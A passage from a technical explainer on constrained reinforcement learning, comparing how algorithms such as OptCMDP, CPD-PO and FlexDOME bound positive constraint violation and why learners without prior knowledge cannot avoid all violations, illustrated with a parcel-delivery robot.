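The budget in step 4 applies to the optimistic cost, which is below the true cost as long as the confidence intervals contain the true values. The linear program therefore never excludes a safe policy, including the best one, π★, which is why the method learns well. However, some unsafe policies also meet the budget.

Suppose the parcel robot already knows where each route leads and has to learn only the costs. The lobby costs 0.8 per step and the back corridor 0.2. With a million episodes and δ = 0.01, L is about 60. After 100 crossings, the algorithm treats the lobby as costing 0.8 − √(60/100), or about 0.03 per step. The optimistic cost of a crossing reaches the budget of 10 only when √(60/n) falls to 0.3, after about 660 crossings. Until then the algorithm treats the lobby as within budget, but each crossing exceeds the budget by 6, for a total positive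 violation of about 4,000.

After that, the algorithm mixes the two routes so that its optimistic estimate of the expected cost is 10. Once the robot has made 10,000 trips on each route, the algorithm still underestimates the cost by about 0.077 per step, or 1.5 per episode, so the true expected cost is about 11.5. After 40,000 trips on each, it is about 10.8. The true expected cost falls toward the budget but stays slightly above it in nearly every episode. A learner that must also work out where each route leads has more uncertainty, which makes its cost estimates more optimistic.

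### Why the excess still grows only like √K

Efroni and colleagues' proof for the positive violation rests on a simple split. Write C̃(πk) for the optimistic cost of the policy in episode k. Then

C(πk) − τ = [C(πk) − C̃(πk)] + [C̃(πk) − τ]

The second bracket is never positive, because the linear program kept the optimistic cost within the budget. So the excess in any episode is at most the first bracket, which is the error in the learner's estimate of its own policy's cost. This error is never negative, because the optimistic cost is an underestimate, so the proof can add up the errors across episodes without relying on safe episodes to cancel unsafe ones.

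The errors add up slowly because each episode's error comes from the places the robot visits, and each visit improves the estimates there. A policy can exceed the budget by a lot only if it leads the robot to places whose cost the algorithm badly underestimates. The error at a place shrinks like 1/√n over n visits, so the total error from those visits grows only like √n. Errors in the transition probabilities shrink at the same rate, but each matters more because where the robot goes next can affect the cost of all remaining steps.

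The positive violation is at most about √(SNH⁴K), plus a term that hardly grows with K. Here N is the number of combinations of state, action and next state that can occur. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds throughout training. The same argument gives the same bound for lost reward, also counted without offsetting.

The formula gives a weak guarantee for a robot of this size. If every state can follow every other, N is 40,000 and the bound is 800,000√K before constants and logarithms. No episode can exceed the budget by more than 10, so the positive violation is at most 10K even without the theorem. The theorem improves on that limit only after 6.4 billion episodes, or about 320 million if each action can lead to only five next states. These are again worst-case figures.

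### Why the multiplier methods had only a signed bound

The other two algorithms, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, combine the same optimistic estimates with the multiplier method. They need much less computation, but they don't guarantee that the optimistic cost of each episode's policy stays within the budget, which the proof depends on. The second bracket in the split can therefore be positive, and the multiplier update controls only the sum of these brackets over many episodes.

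For both algorithms, Efroni and colleagues proved a bound of order √K only on the signed violation. They also had to assume that some policy stays strictly below the budget, whereas OptCMDP needs only a policy that meets it. They believed that the weaker guarantee was due to the methods and not to their proof, since the known convergence results for such price updates concern averages. They left open whether multiplier methods can have stronger guarantees, which mattered because many practical algorithms are of this type. Müller and colleagues were the first to show that they can with an efficient primal-dual algorithm, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) and *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) have since tightened the bounds.

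Müller and colleagues also tested whether the cancellations occur in practice by running both multiplier algorithms on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps. A randomly drawn constraint rarely conflicts with the reward, so they made high-reward actions tend to worsen the constraint value. The policies kept swinging across the limit. The signed violation grew slowly, while the positive violation grew in proportion to the number of episodes. A larger step size made the swings faster, but no step size made them smaller.

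### "Zero" and "bounded" violation that allow offsetting

Some papers describe results about the signed sum in strong terms. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, claim "zero constraint violation" for Triple-Q, an algorithm that learns the value of actions without estimating transition probabilities. They prove that the signed violation is at most zero once K is large enough. Triple-Q achieves this by tightening the budget, the same technique that strict feasibility relies on.

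The requirement that K be large enough is also demanding here. K must be at least (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/ζ)⁵, where ζ is the Slater constant and ι is a logarithmic factor greater than 1. For a robot with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ζ = 6, this is more than 10²⁸ episodes even without ι.

Liu and colleagues (2021) reserve "zero violation" for runs in which every policy is safe. Their "bounded violation" is the signed sum, set to zero if negative, and it must stay below a fixed number however long training lasts. The learner that alternates between costs of 14 and 6 would meet this condition, since its running total is 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. The paper's comparison table lists this O(1) bound in the same column as the √K bound for OptCMDP. The √K bound looks worse, but it limits the positive violation, and neither bound implies the other.

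A count can also depend on which policies it includes. Zhou and colleagues study problems with too many states to list, where the learner must discover a small set of features that describe the transitions. To do so, it takes exploratory actions that differ from those of its computed policy. If these actions are uniformly random throughout, the signed violation of the computed policies grows like √K over K episodes. If the count covers a policy that mixes in the exploratory actions, the best rate they prove is K^(3/4). Over a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, that is about 32,000 instead of 1,000.

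The rate for the positive violation rises from √K to K^(7/8). Zhou and colleagues caution that their guarantees "do not imply per-episode safety during learning".

### What an expected cost leaves out

Both sums use expected costs, as the budget does, so they don't measure how often individual episodes exceed the budget. A learner that always plays a policy with a cost of 10.5 in 95 per cent of episodes and 0.5 in the rest has a positive violation of zero, although nearly all of its episodes exceed the budget.

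If the parcel robot alternates between the lobby and the back corridor, it has a positive violation of 6 in every second episode. If it instead tosses a coin before each delivery, it follows a single randomized policy with an expected cost of 10, and its positive violation is zero. Either way, it crosses the lobby on about half of its deliveries, and the people there notice no difference. The positive violation therefore prevents a learner from offsetting an unsafe policy with a safe one, but a single policy can still offset its bad runs with its good ones.

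One way to close this gap is to set a limit for each step. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another, and the count is the sum of the excesses along the path the learner actually took. With a limit of 0.5 per step, each lobby crossing would add 20 × 0.3 = 6 to the count, whether the robot alternated between routes or chose by coin toss. The excess at each step is still calculated using the average cost of the action taken there, so the count leaves out chance variation in that cost.

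## Can violations be kept small when safe episodes may not offset unsafe ones?

OptCMDP keeps violations small in this setting, with positive violation growing only like √K, but it solves a large linear program before every episode. As Müller and colleagues note, most deep learning methods for constrained problems instead use primal-dual schemes, which need far less computation. Before 2024, no efficient primal-dual method had a sublinear bound on positive violation.

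### Why the price and the policy keep swinging

A primal-dual method corrects the penalty weight only after the policy has missed the budget, so the weight overshoots in both directions. This is why the parcel robot kept switching between its two routes when each update picked the better one under the current weight.

A policy that changes gradually also oscillates. Let p be the probability that the robot crosses the lobby, so that its expected cost is 4 + 12p, which meets the budget exactly at p = 1/2. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of a route by e^(η × score) and rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1. The lobby scores 8 − 12λ more than the corridor, so p rises while λ is below 2/3 and falls while λ is above it. In turn, λ rises while p is above 1/2 and falls while p is below it. Each quantity changes fastest when the other is furthest from its balance point, like the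 position and speed of a frictionless pendulum.

With η = 0.01, a small swing takes about 105 updates, and each swing is about a fifth wider than the last. The growth stops only when the Lagrange multiplier hits its lower limit of zero. A smaller step size slows the swings and their growth, but the robot's behavior still does not settle.

Müller and colleagues also tested versions of the standard algorithms with the damping described below, in the same five-state simulation where they saw such swings. They tried six settings for each algorithm, kept the best setting and averaged the totals over five runs. The damped primal-dual method settled on a nearly optimal safe policy, while the standard one kept swinging.

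The ranking reversed when safe episodes could offset unsafe ones. On these signed counts, the standard methods did better, and their regret could be negative because their policies were unsafe on average and earned more than the best safe policy. The problem was tiny, and the settings were chosen by trial. With the settings from the paper's theorem, the damped method would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

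### Adding friction

The damping comes from two extra terms in the Lagrangian, both multiplied by a small number w:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − τ) + w E(π) + (w/2) λ²

E(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its choices are. It is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for one that picks all actions equally often. The policy maximises L, so it earns a bonus for staying random. The price minimises L, so the squared term pulls it towards zero. This technique is known as regularisation. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

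1. It estimates transition probabilities, rewards and costs from its visit counts, with bonuses that favour unfamiliar actions.
2. It computes the value of each action under the current policy, where a step earns its reward, minus λ times its cost, minus w times the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. Rare actions therefore earn extra.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η × value) and rescales.
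4. It multiplies the price by 1 − ηw, adds η times the estimated excess over the budget, and keeps the result between 0 and a cap U.
5. It plays the policy from step 2 for one episode and updates the counts.

The work per episode amounts to evaluating one policy a few times, which is much cheaper than solving a linear program.

For the parcel robot, the factor 1 − ηw applies to both the price and the policy. With w = 1, η = 0.01 and costs the robot already knows, a small swing now shrinks by about 0.8 per cent per update, so almost none of it remains after 1,000 updates.

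Friction also moves the point where the robot comes to rest. The price stops changing when the amount it loses in step 4, ηwλ, equals the amount it gains, η times the excess. The excess at rest is therefore w times the price. The robot settles at an expected cost of about 10.65 for w = 1 and about 10.07 for w = 0.1. The smaller w cuts the excess about tenfold but provides less friction, so settling is about a hundred times slower. Even at the best step size for each w, a swing takes about 73 updates to shrink to 37 per cent of its width when w = 1, and about 7,200 when w = 0.1.

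### Where the bound of K^0.93 comes from

To prove this, Müller and colleagues define a number Φ that measures how far the current policy and Lagrange multiplier are from the solution of the regularised problem. It combines the distance between the current and solution action probabilities with half the squared difference between the current and solution multipliers. Each update multiplies Φ by 1 − ηw and adds an error from the finite step size and the imperfect estimates. When Φ is small, the current policy's reward and cost are close to those of the solution.

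This argument applies to each policy separately, not to an average over policies. If the learner can compute values exactly, every policy after about 1/ε¹⁰ updates is within ε of the best safe reward and within ε of the budget. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence, and once it happens, safe episodes no longer need to offset unsafe ones.

In an unknown environment, the learner must also balance the bias from w against estimation error. The theorem sets w to K^(−1/7) and lets U, the cap on the Lagrange multiplier, grow like K^(1/14). The bound on the excess contains terms of size wU and 1/U, which are then both about K^(−1/14). An average excess of that size over K episodes adds up to K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The same rate holds for regret without offsetting.

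The average excess under this bound shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, K^0.93 is about 380,000 after a million episodes, while √K is 1,000. Halving the average excess of K^(−1/14) takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound. Müller and colleagues think their analysis is pessimistic because the damped method did better in simulation than the theorem predicts.

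Kitamura and colleagues (2024) improved the rate to K^(6/7) with a similar regularised method, according to *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. K^(6/7) is about 139,000 after a million episodes, and halving the average violation per episode takes 128 times as many episodes.

### A price without memory

The swings arise because the price accumulates past excesses, so another remedy is to change the rule for the price. CPD-PO, the algorithm in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, sets the price to zero if the optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the budget, and to (H + 1)/ζ otherwise, where ζ is the Slater constant. For the parcel robot, the nonzero price is 21/6 = 3.5.

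| Lobby probability | Reward | Cost | Score at a fixed price of 2/3 | Score under the two-price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 16 | 12 | −5 |
| 60% | 12.8 | 11.2 | 12 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 40% | 11.2 | 8.8 | 12 | 11.2 |
| 0% | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

At a fixed penalty weight of 2/3, every mix of routes scores the same, so maximizing the score does not lead the learner to settle on the safe one. Under the two-weight rule, the best safe policy scores higher than any other. No unsafe policy scores above 12, so unsafe policies can no longer make up for a shortfall elsewhere.

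The total shortfall in score therefore limits the total positive violation. Each unit of excess cost adds 2/3 of a unit of reward to the robot's score and subtracts a penalty of 3.5, a net loss of about 2.83. If the shortfalls over a run add up to 2,830, the excesses add up to at most 1,000. A real learner has only estimates of its costs, and the estimation errors add another term of order √K to this limit.

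The penalty for violations can jump from one episode to the next, so the learner faces a reward that keeps changing. CPD-PO handles this by updating its policy with a method built for rewards that an adversary may choose. Its regret without offsetting and its positive violation both grow like √K, the same rate as OptCMDP, and it doesn't need to solve a linear program. Its constants are larger, though. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the violation bound is about 32 million × √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it improves on the trivial limit of 10 per episode only after about 10¹³ episodes.

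CPD-PO needs ζ as an input. If no policy leaves any room under the budget, ζ is zero and the high penalty weight is infinite. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, avoid this with an algorithm called OMDPD. It raises the penalty weight after each episode by a multiple of any excess over the budget and never lowers it, so safe episodes cannot offset an unsafe one. They prove √K bounds without assuming any slack, even when the constraint changes arbitrarily between episodes.

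*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) applies the same idea to problems with too many states to list. It bounds positive violation by using a penalty weight that adds up only the positive estimated excesses. When cost distributions are fixed but unknown, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* also achieves a √K bound, even if no policy stays strictly below the budget.

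### A small total can still end with an unsafe policy

The guarantees for both √K algorithms, CPD-PO and OMDPD, cover totals and averages but not the policy the learner holds at the end. For example, a learner could exceed the budget by 4 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and be safe in all others. Its positive violation after K episodes would be at most 4√K, but its policy in episode 10,000 would be unsafe. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, make the general point that a bound on positive violation applies to the mixture of all policies and not to the last one.

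People usually deploy the last policy, since using the mixture would require storing every policy from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, observe that practitioners do this with primal-dual methods even though the theory covers only the mixture. They replace the damping with a quadratic penalty on the violation. The multiplier then changes only slightly when a policy is well inside the budget, so it does not drop too far and cause the next oscillation.

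Tran and colleagues also found that the bound of Müller and colleagues is so loose because its cap on the Lagrange multiplier grows with the length of training. A fixed cap of about 2H log(eA)/ζ is enough, where A is the number of actions. With this cap, the bias that remains after convergence shrinks in proportion to the regularization weight w, so the learner can use more regularization for the same accuracy. This reduces the number of episodes needed for a final policy within ε of the best reward and of the budget. The number falls from about 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶ when the learner reuses all its past data, or to 1/ε¹⁰ when it collects fresh data for every update. The best known lower bound is 1/ε². The result does not limit violations during training.

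Some of the remaining gap comes from optimisation, not exploration. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, study learners that can compute a policy's reward and cost exactly. Their fastest primal-dual method without strong assumptions on the starting states needs about 1/ε^3.5 updates to reach a good last policy.

### A safety margin that shrinks over time

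All of these methods let the positive violation grow without limit. The learner can stop this growth by aiming below the budget. The fixed margin used for strict feasibility relies on later safe episodes to offset early unsafe ones. Positive violation does not allow this offsetting, so the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately.

FlexDOME, the algorithm in Zuo, Wang and He's *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, uses a margin that starts large and shrinks as the learner's estimates improve. It keeps the two friction terms because large swings would exceed any modest margin. In episode t, the step size is t^(−5/6), the friction is w = t^(−1/6), and the margin is the product of a constant, t^(−1/6) and a slowly growing logarithm.

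In a simplified version, suppose the learner's error can push the cost in episode t above its target by up to 10·t^(−1/2), and the target is t^(−1/6) below the budget. The cost then exceeds the budget by at most 10·t^(−1/2) − t^(−1/6).

| Episode t | Error 10·t^(−1/2) | Margin t^(−1/6) | Excess over the budget, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.68 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
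| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |

Both columns shrink, but the error shrinks faster and falls below the margin after 1,000 episodes. Every policy from then on is safe, so the total excess never rises above about 240, however long training continues.

The actual proof covers four errors in this way. The effect of the starting policy shrinks like t^(−1/2) and the error from the finite step size like t^(−1/3), so both eventually fall below the margin. The estimation error and the bias from the friction shrink like t^(−1/6), the same rate as the margin, so the margin needs a larger constant and the extra logarithm to stay above them.

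The margin lowers reward in every episode. For the parcel robot, each unit of margin lowers the reward of the best available mix by 2/3. Over a million episodes, the margins in the table reduce total reward by about 80,000, or 0.08 per delivery. The sum of t^(−1/6) over K episodes grows like K^(5/6), which is the order of the regret that Zuo, Wang and He prove. This regret is worse than √K, but in exchange the positive violation is nearly constant. FlexDOME's last policy also converges to the best safe one.

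| Algorithm | Positive violation | Regret without offsetting | Covers the last policy | Assumption about safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √K | √K | no | one exists |
| OptAug-CMDP | √K | √K | no | the learner knows one with slack |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | yes | one with slack exists |
| Kitamura and colleagues | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | yes | one with slack exists |
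| CPD-PO | √K | √K | no | one with slack exists, and the learner knows ζ |
| OMDPD | √K | √K | no | one exists |
| FlexDOME | nearly constant | K^(5/6) | yes | one with slack exists, and the learner knows ζ |

The bounds omit logarithmic factors and dependence on problem size. OptAug-CMDP, an earlier algorithm by Müller and others, requires much more computation than a primal-dual method. FlexDOME does not need a known safe policy, but someone has to supply ζ because the cap on its dual variable and its margin both depend on it.

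### What "nearly constant" leaves out

The Õ(1) in FlexDOME's violation bound omits powers of log K, so the total violation may still grow with the number of episodes, K. For example, a factor of (log K)² more than doubles between 10,000 and a million episodes. Growth this slow matters little in practice.

The size of the constant matters much more. The proof counts the largest possible excess for every episode until the margin has fallen to half of ζ. With the parcel robot's 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ζ = 6, the formula for the margin puts that point beyond 10³³ episodes. The guarantee therefore does not limit the violations in any run this robot could complete.

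The prescribed margin is also unusable at this scale, because in the first episode it would be more than a million, against a budget of 10. No policy can meet such a target, so the penalty weight would jump to its cap and stay there. Once the robot had learned the costs, it would almost always take the back corridor.

Zuo, Wang and He tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which reward and constraint conflicted, and averaged the results over five runs. They multiplied the margin by 10^(−5) to make it less conservative. FlexDOME kept the violation near zero throughout, while the standard primal-dual method and the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues oscillated across the limit and accumulated violations. FlexDOME lost somewhat more reward than the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues. When the researchers removed the friction terms, the oscillations returned.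 This is good evidence that a shrinking margin works together with friction on small problems, but the theorem does not cover the margin they used.

The timing of the violations also matters to people near the robot. In the simplified calculation, more than half of the total excess of 240 occurs in the first 100 episodes, and all of it within the first 1,000. A guarantee that the total stops growing is strong for a system that runs for years, but it does little to limit violations in the first weeks.

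### Choosing among ready-made controllers

A stronger combination of results is possible in contextual bandits, a simpler kind of problem. In each round, the learner sees the circumstances, makes one choice and observes its reward and cost. The choice does not affect the circumstances of the next round. For example, a supervisor might pick one of several ready-made controllers for a drone before each flight. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) adapts SquareCB, a known bandit algorithm, to this setting.

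Their learner predicts the reward and cost of every choice with a regression model. It scores each choice and picks high-scoring ones more often, with some randomness for exploration. As in the primal-dual methods, the score is the predicted reward minus the predicted cost times a penalty weight, but here the learner recalculates the weight from scratch in every round. It uses a weight of zero if the resulting policy's predicted cost is within the budget. Otherwise, it uses binary search to find the smallest weight, up to a cap of 2/ζ, that brings the predicted cost down to the budget. Past rounds affect the weight only through the predictions, so unused budget from earlier rounds does not carry over.

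If E is the total squared error of the regression model and A the number of choices, the positive violation over K rounds is at most of order √(AKE). Regret has the same order multiplied by 1/ζ, with or without offsetting. A small slack therefore makes learning more expensive in reward but does not weaken the limit on violations. The reason takes three steps, where B stands for an error of order √(AKE) that does not involve ζ:

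1. The analysis gives regret + (2/ζ) × violation ≤ (2/ζ) × B, up to a constant factor. The cap multiplies the violation on the left, but it also multiplies the prediction errors on the right.
2. A policy can earn more than the best safe policy only by exceeding the budget, and then gains at most 1/ζ per unit of excess. Regret is therefore never below −(1/ζ) × violation.
3. Putting this into the first line leaves (1/ζ) × violation ≤ (2/ζ) × B. The factor 1/ζ cancels, and the violation is at most 2B.

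Nothing cancels in the regret bound, which keeps its factor of 1/ζ. The violation bound of CPD-PO is free of ζ for the same reason.

The learner must still know ζ, or at least an upper limit on the right price, to set the cap. Pandit and colleagues tested several caps in a simulated building where the learner picked one of eight thermostat schedules each day. They measured discomfort as degrees outside the comfort range times hours, with a budget of 10 per day. With a cap of 0.1, below the best price of 0.31, discomfort stayed near 29 for the whole run. Caps of 5 and 10 brought it very close to the budget within about 2,500 rounds, and a cap of 100 did so with slightly higher energy use.

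In the main comparison, on this building and on a simulated drone with six controllers, the new method's violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two older methods whose penalty weights accumulate past excesses. On the drone, its regret without offsetting was also lower, at 57 compared with 94 and 88 for the older methods. The older methods start with a penalty weight of zero and took about 10,000 flights to settle, during which they incurred more than half of their violation. The new method settled within 1,000 flights.

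The budget in these tests applies to the average over all circumstances, so the drone may overshoot more with a heavy load if it overshoots less with a light one. A second version of the algorithm applies the budget to each set of circumstances separately and keeps the same rates, even if an adversary picks the circumstances. It requires a safe choice with slack in every set of circumstances. Neither version handles tasks in which one action changes the circumstances of the next, which Pandit and colleagues leave to future work.

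## Why can't a learner that starts with no knowledge avoid every violation?

OptCMDP, CPD-PO and FlexDOME can all play unsafe policies early in training. Better algorithms can reduce these early violations but cannot rule them out, because a learner with no prior knowledge has to choose its first policy before it has any data.

Suppose the parcel robot arrives in a building with two routes, left and right. The building follows one of two designs, and the robot does not know which. In design A, the left route has an expected cost of 4 and the right route 18. In design B, the costs are swapped. The robot's budget is 10.

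| Probability of going left | Expected cost in design A | Expected cost in design B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 18 |
| 70% | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 11 | 11 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 8.2 |
| 0% | 18 | 4 |

The two costs in each row add up to 22, so at least one exceeds the budget of 10. With no data, the robot chooses its first policy the same way in both designs. Even if it chooses at random, in at least one design its first policy exceeds the budget with probability at least one half. No algorithm can therefore guarantee zero violations here with 99 per cent probability. Both designs contain a route with 6 units of slack, but the robot starts with no data showing which route that is.

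*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) cites a more extreme example from earlier work, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions has an unboundedly good reward and the other an unboundedly bad one. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it can only guess and cannot guarantee low regret.

An agent can fail even if it is allowed not to act. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent sees a description of its situation in each of T rounds and either commits to an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1, but its losses have no limit. The reward for committing is positive in one fully familiar situation and changes by at most L per unit of distance from there.

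In the proof, every situation is at distance T from the familiar one, and a coin toss decides between two worlds. Each commitment earns 1 in the good world and loses LT − 1 in the bad one.

- If the agent never commits, it misses a reward of 1 per round in the good world. Its regret, averaged over the two worlds, is T/2.
- If the agent ever commits, it has seen only zeros up to that point, so the bad world is still as likely as the good one. Its average regret is at least (LT − 1)/2.

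With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the averages are 500 and at least 499.5. Whatever the agent does, its regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of the worlds.

### A safe starting point may not be enough

A learner that already knows some safe actions can also get stuck, if playing them gives no information about the others. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies a learner that picks an action in each of T rounds, observes its loss (a negative reward), and gets a noisy measurement of a constraint function f\*. An action is safe if f\* is at most zero there. The learner starts with a few known safe actions and a set of functions that includes f\*. Every action it plays must be safe, so it cannot satisfy the constraint by randomizing between a safe and an unsafe action.

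In one example, each action is a vector a, and its constraint value f\*(a) is the inner product of a with an unknown vector f of length at most 1. The only action known to be safe is the zero vector. Its constraint value is zero for every possible f, so measuring it repeatedly gives no information about f. Any other action would be unsafe if f pointed in its direction, so a learner that must avoid every violation has to play the zero vector forever.

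The general result concerns a set P\* of actions with three properties:

- Every action in P\* is safe.
- For every action outside P\*, some possible constraint function matches f\* on all of P\* but makes that outside action unsafe.
- The best action in P\* has a loss at least c\* higher than the best safe action overall.

Any learner that must be safe in every round then has a regret of at least T·c\*. The proof goes as follows:

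1. Tell the learner at the start that all of P\* is safe. This can only help it.
2. In the first round, the learner has to choose from P\*, since it cannot yet show that any other action is safe.
3. Its measurement concerns an action in P\*. Even with endless measurements, it could learn at most the exact value of f\* at every action in P\*.
4. By the second property, this knowledge still leaves a possible function under which any given outside action is unsafe. The learner therefore has to stay in P\* in every later round too.
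5. Each round in P\* costs at least c\*, which adds up to T·c\*.

Suppose the manager of the parcel robot's building forbids any single trip with a cost above 10. The robot knows the back corridor, which earns a reward of 8, and has never opened one of the doors. Behind that door is a safe route that earns 12, but nothing the robot can learn in the corridor rules out that the route has a cost of 20. Here c\* is 4, and the robot's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Information about rewards would not help, because the robot could know that the route earns 12 and still be unable to show that it is safe.

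A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ allows a violation with probability up to δ. Until the robot opens the door, its data look the same whether the route behind it is safe or dangerous, so it opens the door with the same probability in both cases. If this probability must stay below 0.01 in the dangerous case, the robot misses the better route in at least 99% of runs in the safe case.

Sridharan and Yoo also give a condition under which such a set exists. For each round, they take the extra loss from choosing only among actions known to be safe and subtract a multiple of the information that the chosen action gives about the constraint. If the long-run average of this difference stays above zero for every way of choosing safe actions, then a set like P\* exists and regret grows in proportion to T. The theorem covers only the long-run limit and assumes that unsafe actions have the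 same loss as the best safe one.

Better starting knowledge can remove the problem. Suppose safety in the vector example means that the inner product is at most a positive number b, and the learner knows that all vectors of length up to b are safe. Small steps in any direction are then safe and informative. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm picks a promising action, shrinks it until it is certainly safe, and plays it. Its regret grows like (d/b)√T, times a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of dimensions.

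### Few or bounded violations remain possible

The lower bound applies only to learners that must never violate the constraint. In the zero-vector example, Sridharan and Yoo analyse a learner that may play any action the data have not yet ruled out. Its regret and total excess both grow only like √T, ignoring logarithms and the number of dimensions. As with OptCMDP, the proof bounds each action's excess separately, so the result also holds for positive violation, although their lemma states it for the signed sum.

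In the example with two building designs, the robot needs only a fixed number of violations to learn which design it is in. It can take the left route 19 times and then choose a route based on whether the average cost was above or below 11. The cost of an episode lies between 0 and 20, so by a standard concentration inequality the chance of a wrong choice is below 1 per cent. If the left route is the expensive one, the robot has exceeded the budget by 19 × 8 = 152 in total. With probability above 99 per cent, it never exceeds the budget again, however long training lasts. FlexDOME extends this idea to larger problems, with nearly constant violation.

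All these bounds require a limit on how much harm one mistake can do. Liaw and Plaut prove that without such a limit, a single careless trial can lead to infinite expected regret. In their construction, this happens to an agent that always commits in the first round, because the loss from committing grows with the distance from the familiar situation, and very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

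### Knowledge that similar actions have similar results

Prior knowledge lets a learner avoid violations if it connects what the learner can measure safely to actions it has not tried. Liaw and Plaut also list two ways to avoid them. The learner can know the constraint completely, which leaves nothing to learn about safety, or it can ask a mentor for help, which requires a capable person to be available.

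*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) gives each decision a safety margin, and a decision is safe if its margin is at least zero. The paper assumes that the learner starts with a few decisions it knows are safe, and that the margin is smooth, meaning it cannot change too quickly between similar decisions. Without the known safe decisions, the learner could fail at its first step, and without smoothness it could judge a decision only by trying it.

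Suppose the parcel robot wants to find out how fast it may drive, and its margin changes by at most 2 for each metre per second of speed. The robot knows that 1.0 metres per second is safe. Each test at a safe speed certifies slightly higher speeds:

| Speed tested (m/s) | Margin, at least | Speeds certified up to (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.55 |

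The general rule certifies a decision x if some decision z that is already known to be safe satisfies

l(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0

where l(z) is a lower bound on the margin at z, L is the largest rate of change, and d is the distance between the two decisions. The lower bound comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every decision, with little uncertainty close to decisions already measured. To get l(z), the learner subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimate.

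Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, GoOSE, adds this rule to an existing algorithm that ignores safety. The existing algorithm proposes a decision, and GoOSE carries it out if it is certified. Otherwise GoOSE measures certified decisions that help judge the proposal, until it either certifies the proposal or gives up on it and requests another. Earlier methods such as SafeOpt and StageOpt explored the whole safe region, including parts that did not matter for the task.

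GoOSE can reach a safe decision only if a chain of certified steps connects it to the starting set. If a good region lies beyond a wide unsafe one, the learner never reaches it, and its regret relative to the best decision in that region grows in proportion to T.

Safety depends on the assumed rate L being high enough. If the true margin can change by 4 for each metre per second, the first step from 1.0 to 1.3 could take the robot to a margin of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, which is unsafe. The robot may not be able to detect this risk from its data, because the margin can change slowly at all the speeds tested so far and then drop sharply. If L is too high, the robot stays safe but has to take smaller steps and may stop increasing its speed earlier.

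### A known model of what affects safety

In many tasks, much of what the learner must discover affects only the reward. For example, a robot needs a map of the stairs to avoid them, but the same map works for any destination. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) therefore assumes that an expert supplies a small model of the part of the environment that determines the cost.

This model merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to safety. It can merge two states if every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. For the parcel robot, the model might keep the robot's position and the people nearby but drop the address on the parcel. With this model, the learner can calculate the exact expected cost of any policy that ignores the dropped details, so it can find a safe policy before it has any data.

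Such a policy may earn less than the best safe one. In a small test problem, the learner moves to one of two states, the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Each state offers a risky action with a cost of 1 and a safe action with a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.1. The risky action earns 1 in the first state, and the safe action earns 1 in the second. The safety model merges the two states because their costs are the same.

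- A policy that treats the two states alike can take the risky action with probability 0.1. It earns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- A policy that distinguishes them takes the risky action only in the first state, with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. It earns 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the same cost.

To use the better policy safely, the learner has to know how often it reaches the first state. If it optimistically assumes 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9, it takes the risky action with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The true expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, over the budget of 0.1.

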